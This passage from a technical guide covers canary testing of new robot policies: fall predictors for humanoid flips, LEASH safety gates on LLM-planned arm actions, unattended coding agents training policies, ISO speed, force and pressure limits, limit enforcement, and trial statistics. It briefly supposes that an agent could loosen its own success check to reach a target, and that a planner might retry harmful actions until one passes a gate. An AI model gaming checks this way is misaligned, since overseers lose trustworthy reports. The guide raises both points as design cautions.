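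Neither detector needs examples of failure, which suits a canary test because a new candidate policy has not yet failed on the robot. Agia tested the approach on simulated tasks, such as closing a box, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair. The two detectors catch different faults. If a policy steadily pushes a cup in the wrong direction, its actions are consistent, so only the progress detector will catch the fault. The cup may already be on the floor by then, so a progress detector is better at ending a hopeless attempt than at preventing a collision.

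*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VAPS (viability-aware policy selection), a system for humanoid robots doing flips, which last only one or two seconds. VAPS switches among three policies. The nominal policy performs the flip, the abort policy abandons it and tries to land on both feet, and the protective-fall policy lets the robot fall but tries to keep its head and hands from hitting the ground.

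The nominal policy cannot recover once the robot strays too far from the reference motion, because its training ended each simulated flip at that point. The team trained both backup policies in simulation, starting from moments when disturbances had thrown the robot off course under the nominal policy.

VAPS has two predictors, one for the nominal policy and one for the abort policy. Each uses the robot's last 20 sets of readings to estimate the probability that its policy will avoid a fall over the next 50 control steps, or one second. A fall here means that any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground. At each step, VAPS applies this rule:

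- If the nominal policy's estimate is above 0.2, continue the flip.
- If it is not, but the abort policy's estimate is above 0.87, abort.
- Otherwise, begin a protective fall.

During a flip, the robot can move down this list but not back up. The threshold of 0.2 looks low because the team allowed false alarms in at most 1 per cent of stable simulated flips. A higher threshold would give the abort policy more time but also interrupt more flips that would have succeeded.

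Ju and colleagues tested a Unitree G1 doing a front flip and a LimX Oli doing a side flip, both in simulation with random disturbances.

| Share of simulated flips | G1, nominal only | G1, with VAPS | Oli, nominal only | Oli, with VAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip completed | 62.1% | 59.6% | 80.7% | 79.2% |
| Head hit the ground | 27.7% | 1.6% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Hand hit the ground | 36.6% | 8.8% | 19.3% | 4.8% |
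| Any fall | 37.9% | 26.1% | 19.3% | 9.1% |

VAPS lowered the success rate on the G1 by 2.5 percentage points and prevented most head impacts. In a separate simulated test, the nominal policy's predictor detected 91.7 per cent of falls, with an average warning of 0.416 seconds. An operator who takes half a second to react could not have used that warning, even if it had appeared on a screen. The networks, however, took an average of 0.29 milliseconds to run at the step where VAPS switched policies.

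The results on the physical Oli are encouraging but rest on few trials. In 13 side flips, the predictor flagged all five failures. It raised no false alarms in the eight successful flips, but eight are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. When the team triggered the backup policies by hand, the abort policy landed the robot on its feet in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall spared the head and hands in 12 of 16. In 18 trials of the whole system, with a threshold that made handovers more frequent, the policy that VAPS finally selected achieved its aim in 15. That is a good result for reducing repair costs, but a stop that protects a person would have to be far more reliable.

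The experiment closest to a canary used policies that were still in training. Ju and colleagues trained a nominal policy from scratch, saved a copy every 2,000 training iterations and ran all 16 copies under VAPS. They report that VAPS protected the head at every stage of training without reducing the nominal policy's success. They do not describe this as a hardware test, and it was probably a simulation, like their other tests across many policies. The result is evidence that one supervisor can handle both poor and good candidates, but it does not show that anyone has safely run 16 half-trained policies on a physical humanoid.

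For each new nominal policy, only its predictor needs retraining, because the two backup policies and the abort predictor depend on the states at which they take over, not on the nominal network. If a team loads a new candidate but keeps the old predictor, the monitor will have been trained on a different policy's errors.

Ju and colleagues also tried to replace the three policies and two predictors with a single network. With one version, trained to flip while avoiding damaging contact, the robot hit its head in 24 per cent of simulated runs. With the best of the networks trained to imitate VAPS, it did so in about 10 per cent. These networks had partly learned how to fall, but not when to abandon the flip. This is good evidence for keeping the decision to stop outside the policy under test.

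### Actions that are harmful but within the limits

LEASH deals with actions that stay within speed, force and position limits but are dangerous because of what the objects are. A language model plans the arm's actions, and a separate, faster model checks them against the current camera images and 13 written safety rules. A task gate checks the instruction before planning starts, and an action gate checks each proposed movement. A commit gate checks the scene again just before the robot opens its gripper or pours, in case someone has put a hand in the basket since the movement began.

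Only the task gate can end a task. The other two gates block an action and leave the planner to propose a different one or give up. Zhu and colleagues chose this because the checking model has limited reasoning ability, but it lets a weak planner keep proposing bad actions until one gets through.

On the physical arm, each planner attempted 13 tasks once without LEASH and once with it. Harmful runs fell from 2 to 0 each for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, from 3 to 0 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 5 to 0 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 10 to 5 for Grok 4.7. A planner could complete 13 runs without harm and still have a fairly high harm rate, so the larger simulated test, with 276 runs per planner and condition, is more convincing. In that test, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11.2 per cent to zero.

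Some of Grok 4.7's remaining harm came from unstable motion that hit the table and the camera on the arm's wrist. Checking the meaning of an action does little to prevent such collisions. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, moved the arm so unpredictably in preliminary tests that the team excluded it from the physical experiment to protect the robot and the operators. Those preliminary tests served as a hardware canary, though *LEASH* does not use the term.

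### What happens when nobody watches?

Xiao and colleagues let coding agents improve policies on eight robot stations without continuous supervision. Each station had two arms, cameras, a computer and its own agent. The agents wrote training code, started attempts on the arms, studied the logs and videos, and copied successful changes from one another. Nobody was assigned to approve individual commands or attempts.

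The stations had four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into a target area (the Push-T task), inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics processor in its socket on a circuit board, and cutting the tail off a zip tie with scissors. Hard limits confined the arms to a region and range of motion sufficient for the task. If an arm broke a limit, the attempt ended immediately and counted as a failure, and the robot reset the scene for the next one.

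A cap on the gripper's force protected the parts and fixtures. The gripper closed until it reached a set force, not a set width, so a bad grasp ended in a stall instead of a crushed part. The six joints of each arm followed commanded positions, and the gripper's force cap did not restrict them, so limits on position and motion had to keep the arm from swinging into something.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99 per cent on tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. They count an attempt as successful if the robot completes the task within eight retries. They allow retries because a useful robot should recover from its mistakes, and the policy can respond to each failure on the next try. But a robot can score well on this measure even if many of its tries fail while in contact with the hardware. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded in only 40 per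 cent of them would still complete about 99 per cent of attempts with eight retries. A canary should record every failed try, since each one could cause damage such as a bent pin.

The project also gives a small example of the gap between simulation and reality. Three coding agents, based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, wrote rule-based controllers for Push-T. All three succeeded in simulation, two of them reaching 95 per cent in about two hours, but two of the three failed on the real robots. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to friction, robot dynamics and object movements that varied between attempts and between stations. One task and three agents are too few to estimate how often controllers that succeed in simulation fail on real robots.

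People still did much of the work, mostly before the unattended phase. They set the goals, recorded a few minutes of successes and failures for each task, and specified how accurate and fast the automatic success check had to be. The agents then wrote the safety boundaries, reset routines and success checks, and people assessed them. Once these were finished, the agents could use them but not change them. This restriction is essential because an agent told to reach 50 successes in a row could otherwise do so by loosening the definition of success.

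A fixed success check can be wrong, and without an observer, its errors go uncorrected into the score. For the zip tie, the check combined two camera views because a single view could make an unfastened tie look fastened. A person at the table would notice a mistake like that within a few attempts, but an agent that receives only the score may train the next policy to repeat the failure.

An observer also adds information that the limits do not record. A note that "the operator pressed stop because the cup was tilting" is more useful to the next designer than an entry showing that an arm left its region. A person may also notice a loose gripper pad or a new noise from a joint. An automatic station resets the scene and continues, so the wear looks like a decline in the policy. Automatic resets also work only if the robot can undo what went wrong, and although it can pick up a dropped pin,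 it cannot put spilled coffee back in the cup.

Running a robot unattended makes most sense when a team needs hundreds of attempts and has already tested the limits, the reset and the success check under supervision. Ten attempts with the canteen arm would take perhaps half an hour of an operator's time, so running it unattended would save little.

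## Which speed and force limits are used, and what enforces them?

An arm moving at 25 per cent of its normal speed has one sixteenth of its normal kinetic energy, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed. In the usual model of a robot hitting a person, peak force is proportional to speed, so it falls only to a quarter of its normal value.

In a course for people who train policies for low-cost arms, Robotics Center tells them to cap speed at 50 per cent of maximum for their first physical attempts, and to drop to 30 per cent if the first one looks jerky or imprecise. These caps reduce the arm's kinetic energy to 25 and 9 per cent of its maximum. The advice is reasonable, but Robotics Center offers no evidence for either cap.

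The same percentage cap also allows different speeds on different robots. A 30 per cent cap allows 0.6 m/s on an arm whose gripper can reach 2 m/s, but only 0.15 m/s on one whose gripper can reach 0.5 m/s. A canary plan should therefore state the cap in metres per second and name the part of the robot it applies to, because an arm's elbow can swing quickly while the gripper hardly moves.

### The 250 mm/s limit

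ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, sets an absolute limit of 250 mm/s on reduced speed, which is less than a fifth of walking pace. The limit appears in Part 2, which is for companies that build robots into a workplace. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, lists reduced speed as a mandatory safety function in the 2025 edition of Part 2, with a setting that "shall be no greater than 250 mm/s". A team can therefore choose a lower setting.

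The 250 mm/s limit applies to manual operation, in which a person stands near the robot and moves it with a hand-held control, for example to teach it positions. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2025 edition of Part 1 has requirements for automatic, manual reduced-speed and manual high-speed modes. The operator chooses the mode with a selector that locks in each position, or with a substitute such as an access code. A learned policy normally runs in automatic mode, where the robot may move much faster, so a team that wants a 250 mm/s cap for a canary has to set it deliberately.

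Many canaries also fall outside the standard's scope. In the introduction to Part 1, ISO (2025) describes an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), a clause-by-clause comparison of the 2011 and 2025 editions, lists exclusions for consumer products, service robots that interact with the public, and hygienic applications. A canteen kitchen could well fall outside the standard for one of these reasons. Its engineers can still use the figure, but they can't claim that the standard covers their trial.

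A 250 mm/s cap mainly gives people time to react, as the canteen arm's stopping distances showed. Hartmann and colleagues note that for robots with no built-in function to limit stopping time or distance, the standard requires measured stopping data at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, load and reach. If the manufacturer has published these figures, a team that caps its arm at 33 per cent can start from them and check them on its own robot.

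An arm moving at the 250 mm/s cap can still hurt someone, depending on its mass, which body part it hits and whether that body part can move away.

### How hard does a moving arm hit a person?

The most widely cited model comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016 for robots working close to people. It treats the robot as one mass, the body part as another, and the soft tissue between them as a spring. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive its speed limit step by step:

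1. A robot with effective mass m_robot moves at speed v towards a body part with mass m_body, which is at rest.
2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum stays constant, this shared speed is v × m_robot / (m_robot + m_body).
3. By then, the two masses together have lost ½μv² of kinetic energy, where μ is the reduced mass and 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot.
4. The lost energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k.
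5. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

v = F / √(μk)

Here, v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person just before contact, in metres per second. F is the highest permitted force in newtons, k is the stiffness of the body part in newtons per metre, and μ is the reduced mass in kilograms. The reduced mass is always smaller than either of the two masses, because the lighter one is pushed back on contact.

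The specification describes the collision as fully inelastic, meaning that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the limit doesn't depend on this assumption, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, and whether the bodies then separate doesn't affect that peak.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest, which are a force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and a mass of 40 kg. It also reproduces the specification's rule that a robot's effective mass is the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg payload, including the gripper, has an effective mass of 11 kg.

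μ = (40 × 11) / (40 + 11) ≈ 8.63 kg

√(μk) = √(8.63 × 25,000) ≈ 464

At the specification's ordinary force limit of 140 N, the speed limit is about 0.30 m/s. For a brief impact, the specification doubles the permitted force to 280 N, which raises the speed limit to 280/464, or about 0.60 m/s.

At 0.60 m/s, the arm carries 2.0 joules of kinetic energy, about 1.6 joules of which compress the chest by 11 mm. In the model, the force peaks about 29 milliseconds after first contact. An operator with a hand on the stop button can't react in time to reduce that peak, so the speed cap has to be active before the arm touches anyone.

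### Brief impacts and clamping

The ordinary limit applies to quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps the body against something, and is doubled for transient contact, a brief impact from which the body can recoil. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face. Zanella and colleagues report that, under the specification, contact is transient if it lasts less than half a second.

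The limits are based largely on a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and noted when the pressure became painful. The limits therefore protect against pain, which usually starts well before injury, so they leave some margin. But the researchers did not test children or impacts. The doubling for brief contact is an extrapolation, although Zanella and colleagues consider it consistent with other experiments. According to the specification, the data are limited and may need revision.

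Clamping also affects the calculation. If a person's back is against a wall, their chest can't recoil, so it behaves like an extremely large mass and the reduced mass equals the robot's effective mass. The specification permits less force for clamping but doesn't change the body's mass in the formula. Zanella and colleagues argue that this can underestimate the risk, especially for the neck, arms and hands.

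The difference is easy to calculate for the 11 kg arm, using the body values that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce.

| Body part | Brief impact, free to recoil | Clamped, specification's formula | Clamped, unable to recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.60 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 1.23 m/s | 0.61 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 1.36 m/s | 0.68 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Face | 0.13 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

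The speed limit is 1.36 m/s for a free hand, which the arm can push aside because the hand's effective mass is only 0.6 kg. The limit falls to 0.15 m/s when the hand is trapped flat against a tray, which could happen to someone who reaches in to straighten a cup. At 250 mm/s, the arm would exceed the limit for a trapped hand by about two thirds.

Lighter arms can also need speed limits well below the manual speed limit. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a Franka arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg and no gripper. For contact with the face, the limits were 0.15 m/s if the head could move and 0.10 m/s if it could not.

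The specification is also unclear about contacts that are both brief and clamped, such as the first tenth of a second after the gripper traps a hand. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) describes four ways to interpret the specification, which can lead to different assessments of the same contact. The choice of interpretation matters a lot to a factory that loses output with every cut in speed, but a team running ten attempts with a new policy can use the strictest one.

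The rule that effective mass equals half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it is not cautious enough. Calculating effective mass from the joint angles and the direction of contact is more exact. Zanella and colleagues estimate that a robot could sometimes move more than ten times faster if its effective mass and the body part it might hit were known, and clamping were known to be impossible. A canary test gains little from this approach, because it adds a perception system that could be wrong.

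Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead allow higher speed by adjusting the controller so that the arm responds to contact as if it were lighter. They tested this method in simulation. A canary should not use it to justify a higher speed cap, because the arm would respond with its full mass if the controller failed.

A speed cap also does little to limit the force of a sustained clamp. Once the arm has stopped against a trapped hand, its kinetic energy is gone, but the motors may still be pushing towards the target. The force then depends on how hard the controller allows them to push, so the trial needs a force limit as well.

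### Why sharp tools need a pressure limit

The same force does more harm on a smaller area. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has separate limits for force and pressure. According to IBF Solutions, force limits usually govern contact with a large surface, such as a padded arm, while pressure limits govern contact with sharp edges on a tool or on the object the robot holds.

A pressure limit allows a force equal to the permitted pressure multiplied by the contact area. Suppose the limit is 150 N per square centimetre. A flat pad of 1 square centimetre could press with 150 N, so the chest's force limit of 140 N applies first. The corner of a metal bracket might touch over only 0.1 square centimetres, which lowers the permitted force to 15 N. In the chest example, that reduces the speed limit for clamping from 0.30 m/s to about 0.03 m/s.

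Energy alone isn't enough to make this distinction either. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle causes sharp pain because it concentrates the force, while the ball may cause none.

Zanella and colleagues also point out that the tables of permitted force assume a nominal contact area of 1 square centimetre or less. Engineers who know that the real area is larger can justify a higher force, but a gripper, tool or broken cup can make the contact area much smaller. A canary at 3 cm per second would be tediously slow, and it is easier to cover the bracket or replace the tool. The LEASH tests used silicone knives for this reason.

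### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2 of ISO 10218. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits went into an annex of the new edition unchanged, so the chest calculation gives the same answer under either document. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard now requires limiting force, although the table of body limits is in an informative annex. On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards. According to IBF Solutions, machines that follow them are now presumed to meet the safety requirements the standards cover.

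The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot", and ISO now holds that only an application can be collaborative. Hartmann and colleagues list what an application includes: the robot, its tool, the objects it handles, the task program and any supporting machines. A new policy therefore changes the application even if the arm stays the same. An arm sold by its manufacturer as safe around people may no longer be safe if a new policy makes it carry a fork.

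The 2025 edition sets different reliability requirements for different safety functions. It expresses them as performance levels, from PL a (lowest) to PL e (highest). At PL d, a safety function should have less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and at PL c fewer than three. The previous edition generally required PL d throughout. IBF Solutions gives the new default levels for four functions:

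| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all dangerous motion when someone triggers it | PL c |
| Protective stop | Ends dangerous motion when a protective device triggers it | PL d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when the operator releases the device | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps speed at or below the chosen setting | PL d |

The speed limit therefore has a stricter default than the emergency stop. This makes sense for a canary test because the limit works throughout every attempt, while the emergency stop depends on someone noticing danger and pressing a button. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a more detailed risk assessment.

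Part 1 also introduces Class I for weak robots, which need only PL b or an equivalent level. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Class I robot has a moving arm of no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. A 20 kg arm is therefore too heavy for Class I, even if a canary test temporarily caps its speed.

An ordinary speed setting in a policy's configuration file has no performance level. It may work every time the team tries it, but nobody has assessed what happens if the program crashes or someone loads the wrong file.

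### How a canary's cap is chosen

The force cap must be lower than the force that would hurt a person or damage the robot or an object. It must also allow the most force the task needs, but not much more, because extra force adds risk without helping the robot do the task.

Suppose the canteen arm's gripper must lift a full plastic cup that weighs 3 N, and the coefficient of friction between the cup and the gripper pads is 0.4. Two fingers that squeeze with force F can hold up a weight of 2 × 0.4 × F, so the gripper needs at least 3.75 N. The engineers allow 6 N to cover acceleration and damp pads. They then squeeze a few spare cups in a test stand, and the weakest one buckles at 20 N. The limit for a clamped hand is 140 N, provided the gripper's fingertips are not sharp. A cap of 10 N suits this gripper because it is above the 6 N allowed for the task and half the force that buckled the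 weakest cup.

Objects often break at forces that people would hardly notice. One task in *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training policies directly on real robots, was to insert a component with fragile pins into a circuit board. The injury limit has no effect on the choice of force limit here. A controller that resists displacement too strongly can bend the pins, while one that yields too easily may not move the component into place quickly.

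If the task needs more force than the cup can withstand, no force limit will both protect the cup and allow the task to succeed. The team should change the hardware, perhaps with softer pads or sturdier cups. Raising the limit because the candidate keeps failing would mean tuning it to help the policy pass instead of setting it to protect the cup.

The team can choose the speed cap in the same way. For the 11 kg arm, the strictest relevant limit for protecting people is 0.15 m/s, which applies if a hand could get trapped against the tray. Keeping everyone behind the line should prevent that, but someone could cross it by mistake. If the arm travels 60 cm to place a cup, it needs 4 seconds at 0.15 m/s and 2.4 seconds at 0.25 m/s. The slower speed adds only 16 seconds over ten attempts, so the team has little reason to choose the faster one unless the policy can't do the task at the slower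 speed.

A limit set far above what the task needs may offer little protection. In *EndoRSI*, the limit on forward motion was too high to prevent lunges.

### Ways to enforce a limit

**Scaling** multiplies every action by a fixed number, such as 0.25. If the policy's actions are small changes in position, the arm moves a quarter as far in each step and keeps its direction. If they are absolute positions, scaling sends the arm to the wrong place, so engineers have to slow the movement towards each target instead. Scaling also sets no maximum, so a faulty command that is 100 times too large is still 25 times too large.

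**Clipping** enforces a maximum by replacing any value above the limit with the limit itself, but it can change the direction in which the arm moves. Suppose the policy asks for 40 units forward and 10 to the left, and each axis has a limit of 20. Clipping each axis separately gives 20 forward and 10 left, so the arm moves 27 degrees left of straight ahead instead of 14. The team can keep the original direction by reducing both values by the same factor, to 20 and 5.

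**A limit on the rate of change** prevents sudden jumps between commands, even when both are small enough to pass the clip. After the lunges, *EndoRSI* added a limit on how fast the forward command could rise. If the same limit applied when the command fell, the robot would take as long to stop pushing as it took to start. A stop command should bypass the limit, or at least have a much higher one.

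**Bounding the position error** limits how hard a compliant controller can push. Such a controller acts like a spring and damper between the gripper's actual position and its target. If an obstacle blocks the gripper while the target keeps moving, the distance between them grows, and so does the force. Luo and colleagues limit the force by keeping the target within a fixed distance, Δ, of the gripper.

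In their set-up, the policy sends a new target ten times a second, and the controller updates the motors a thousand times a second. The spring and damper produce this force:

force = k_p × e + k_d × (rate of change of e)

Here, e is the difference between actual and target position, k_p is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and k_d is the damping. If e can never exceed Δ in either direction, the force stays below:

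k_p × Δ + 2 × k_d × Δ × f

where f is the number of controller updates per second. The factor of 2 covers the most extreme change, in which the error goes from −Δ to +Δ between two updates. The controller adds two further terms, a feed-forward force and a correction for the arm's own motion, which this bound does not include.

Suppose k_p is 2,000 N/m, k_d is 80 N·s/m and Δ is 5 mm. The spring term can contribute at most 10 N, but at 1,000 updates per second the damping term can add up to 800 N. Reaching 800 N would require the error to change by 10 mm in one millisecond, which is very unlikely if the controller smooths its targets, as theirs does. For an arm that presses steadily on a tray, 10 N is the useful estimate. The full 810 N bound is far too loose to use as an injury limit.

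Luo and colleagues considered clipping the policy's actions instead, but this can make the arm very slow, because the bound Δ may be only a few micrometres for delicate parts. If a policy could move the target only 10 micrometres at a time, ten times a second, the gripper would need almost 17 minutes to travel 10 cm. When the fast controller applies the bound, the target can move ahead a thousand times a second, and the same trip can take as little as 10 seconds. The bound then slows the arm very little in open space but still limits the force when something blocks it.

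Luo and colleagues tested the bound on a Franka arm by commanding it to keep moving into a hard surface. The logs show that the controller held the target near the surface but did not interfere with a fast movement through open air. Policies trained with the package succeeded in all 100 attempts at each of three tasks. These experiments compared training methods, not controllers with and without the bound, so they don't show how many bent pins it prevented. Luo and colleagues nevertheless call the bound crucial for tasks that involve contact.

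**A joint-torque threshold** stops the arm when a joint meets more resistance than expected. The force it allows depends on how far from the joint the contact is, so a threshold of 10 newton-metres allows 20 N at 50 cm but 100 N at 10 cm. It also reacts only after contact has begun, and the arm then needs time to brake. The force on a chest peaks after about 29 milliseconds, and the force on a hard object peaks sooner. A threshold is therefore better at ending a clamp than at softening an impact.

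**Safety-rated limits** run in the robot's own safety controller. Hartmann and colleagues list several in the 2025 edition of Part 1, including limits on speed, position, stopping time and stopping distance. These functions check the robot's actual movement. If the robot breaks a limit, the controller typically stops it instead of trimming the command. An unusually active policy could trigger many stops, so setting an ordinary command clip a little below the safety-rated limit is practical. The clip handles routine excesses, so a safety stop then means that something else has gone wrong.

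The new edition also requires a way to verify safety settings, such as a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A team can write the checksum in its trial record and compare it before each attempt to detect changes, such as a raised speed limit.

Some more flexible methods limit energy directly. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) uses the energy F²/2k as its limit, which is about 1.6 joules for the chest at 280 N. An energy tank is a software record of how much energy the controller may still use to drive the robot. Once the tank is empty, the controller can't add more energy. Zanella and colleagues warn that a tank that starts with too much energy may never run out, and would then offer no practical protection. A robot can also release a permitted amount of energy dangerously fast, so some designs limit power as well.

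Another option is a safety filter, which makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the robot within its limits. It interferes less than a crude clip, but its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot. For a first canary test, a clip is probably the better choice because an engineer can check it in five minutes.

### Which limits survive a failure of the policy computer?

The computer running the policy can freeze or keep sending bad commands. A speed or force limiter will keep working through either fault only if it runs on separate hardware and needs no instructions from that computer to enforce the limits.

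| Limiter | Where it usually runs | If the policy computer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | In the policy program | Fails with it |
| Clipping or rate limit | In the policy program or a separate runtime | Holds only if it runs on another computer |
| Position-error bound | In the fast motor controller | Holds if that controller has its own computer |
| Joint-torque threshold | In the robot's controller | Normally holds |
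| Safety-rated limit | In the robot's safety controller | Holds |

If commands stop arriving, the arm usually moves to the last commanded position and stays there, but if the last command was a speed, it may keep moving at that speed until something stops it. Even with a cap of 0.15 m/s, the arm can travel another 30 cm in two seconds. Speed commands therefore need a watchdog, like the one in *EndoRSI*, to set them to zero.

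Robotics Center tells operators to stay at the emergency stop or be ready to press Ctrl+C, which interrupts a running program. But Ctrl+C works only if the computer still responds to the keyboard, and interrupting the program doesn't necessarily stop the motors.

The team can test these failures by causing them while the arm makes a slow, pre-set movement in an empty space. An engineer unplugs the network cable between the policy computer and the robot, and later suspends the program that sends commands. The arm should stop within a known distance each time.

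### Commanded force and measured force

A force setting of 10 N limits how hard the controller may push, but the robot can still exert more than 10 N because a moving arm also has momentum. The collision model gives a peak of about 116 N when the 11 kg arm hits a chest at 0.25 m/s. At the same speed and force setting, the peak is about 415 N if the arm hits a camera mount that is ten times as stiff as the chest and bolted to the table. Flexible joints in the arm would reduce the peak somewhat, but the force setting alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

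The hard-surface tests in *SERL* have a similar limitation. The published logs compare commanded positions with the gripper's actual position. They are good evidence that the controller restricted its target, but they don't include the contact force.

Engineers can measure that force in several ways. A sensor between the arm and the gripper measures forces on the gripper directly, but it can't detect a collision with the elbow, and Luo and colleagues warn that it can be noisy and hard to calibrate. Sensors in the joints can detect contact anywhere along the arm. Software subtracts the torque expected from gravity and motion and treats the rest as contact. If someone enters the wrong payload, the weight of the cup can register as a collision. Many low-cost arms have no torque sensors and estimate torque from motor current, but friction in the gears can hide small forces.

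A test rig avoids these problems because it measures the force at the point of impact. It typically has a force sensor behind a spring that matches the stiffness of a body part, and engineers can add pressure-sensitive film to record how the force spreads. The rig's mass affects the result. The device in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) had a mass of 5.3 kg, compared with the specification's 0.6 kg for a hand. In the collision model, an 11 kg arm hits that device with about two and a half times the force it would exert on a free hand at the same speed. This makes the test conservative for a free hand, but testing for a clamped hand requires a rig that can't move.

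The sensor also has to be fast enough. One that takes a reading every 50 milliseconds can miss the peak of a chest impact, while one that takes a reading every millisecond records nearly 30 before the peak.

The team should make these measurements with a pre-set movement before loading the candidate policy. The first test can run at 0.05 m/s against a fixed rig with a chest-like spring, where the model predicts a peak force of 26 N for the 11 kg arm. If the rig measures 34 N, the arm's effective mass in that position may be higher than in the model. Peak force should grow in proportion to speed, so the engineers would lower the speed limit for a clamped chest from 0.27 to about 0.21 m/s, then repeat the test at a slightly higher speed to check the new limit.

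## How many attempts are made, and when is the trial stopped?

If the canteen arm places all ten cups without a mishap, its observed failure rate is zero, but its true failure rate could still be one in five. The true rate is the share of attempts that would fail if the trial went on indefinitely under the same conditions.

### What a clean run proves

If a policy fails in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a confidence bound, a limit on the true failure rate from a method that is wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time:

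upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten attempts without a failure, the upper bound on the policy's failure rate is 26 per cent. A policy that fails more often than that would complete all ten less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three | Operator's time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 30 minutes |
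| 20 | 14% | 15% | 1 hour |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 3 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% | 15 hours |

The rule of three estimates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The estimate is too pessimistic for five attempts but close enough from about 20. Halving the bound takes twice as many clean attempts.

The bound covers only the event the team counted. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test policies whose suppliers keep the inner workings secret. An attempt fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a policy reached its goal in all 10,000 attempts but exceeded the safety budget in 10.6 per cent of them, so a team that counted only missed goals would have given it an excellent bound.

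Xiao and colleagues required their coding agents to reach 50 consecutive successes at inserting pins. If those were 50 independent attempts in a single block, the formula gives an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the failure rate, or a lower bound of about 94 per cent on the success rate. Each attempt allowed up to eight retries, so the 94 per cent applies to succeeding within nine tries, not to each try.

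Even a policy that succeeds in 99 per cent of attempts has only a 60 per cent chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Its developers will often need several tries to get such a streak, but allowing extra tries also gives a weaker policy more chances to pass by luck.

### How many attempts are needed after a failure?

One failure in ten attempts raises the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate from 26 to 39 per cent. The team then needs more attempts to reach a given bound than it would have needed with no failures. GS and colleagues calculated how many attempts it takes to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that a policy fails in no more than 5 per cent of attempts.

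| Failures | Attempts needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

They used the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have a 10 per cent chance of occurring. With no failures, the method reduces to the formula above, with 0.10 in place of 0.05, so 45 attempts without a failure are enough here for the same 5 per cent bound that takes 59 in the earlier table.

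The number of attempts needed grows quickly because a policy that fails in 4.4 per cent of attempts is hard to tell from one that fails in 5 per cent. One simulated policy failed in 460 of 10,000 attempts, or 4.6 per cent, but did not qualify because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 per cent after a correction for testing it under nine noise settings. On the canteen arm, 10,000 attempts would take 500 hours.

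GS and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, but the table depends only on the numbers of attempts and failures, so it applies equally to a real arm. They suggest continuing to sample only while the early results leave certification possible. That saves attempts, but the table is valid only if the number of attempts is fixed in advance. A team that planned 45 attempts, saw one failure and extended the trial to 77 would pass a policy with a true failure rate of 5 per cent about 14.5 per cent of the time, rather than 10 per cent.

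### What ten attempts miss

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a dangerous policy passes the trial. A candidate that does something hazardous in 10 per cent of its attempts will complete ten attempts without a hazard 35 per cent of the time.

| True rate of hazardous attempts | Passes 10 | Passes 20 | Passes 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |
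| 30% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

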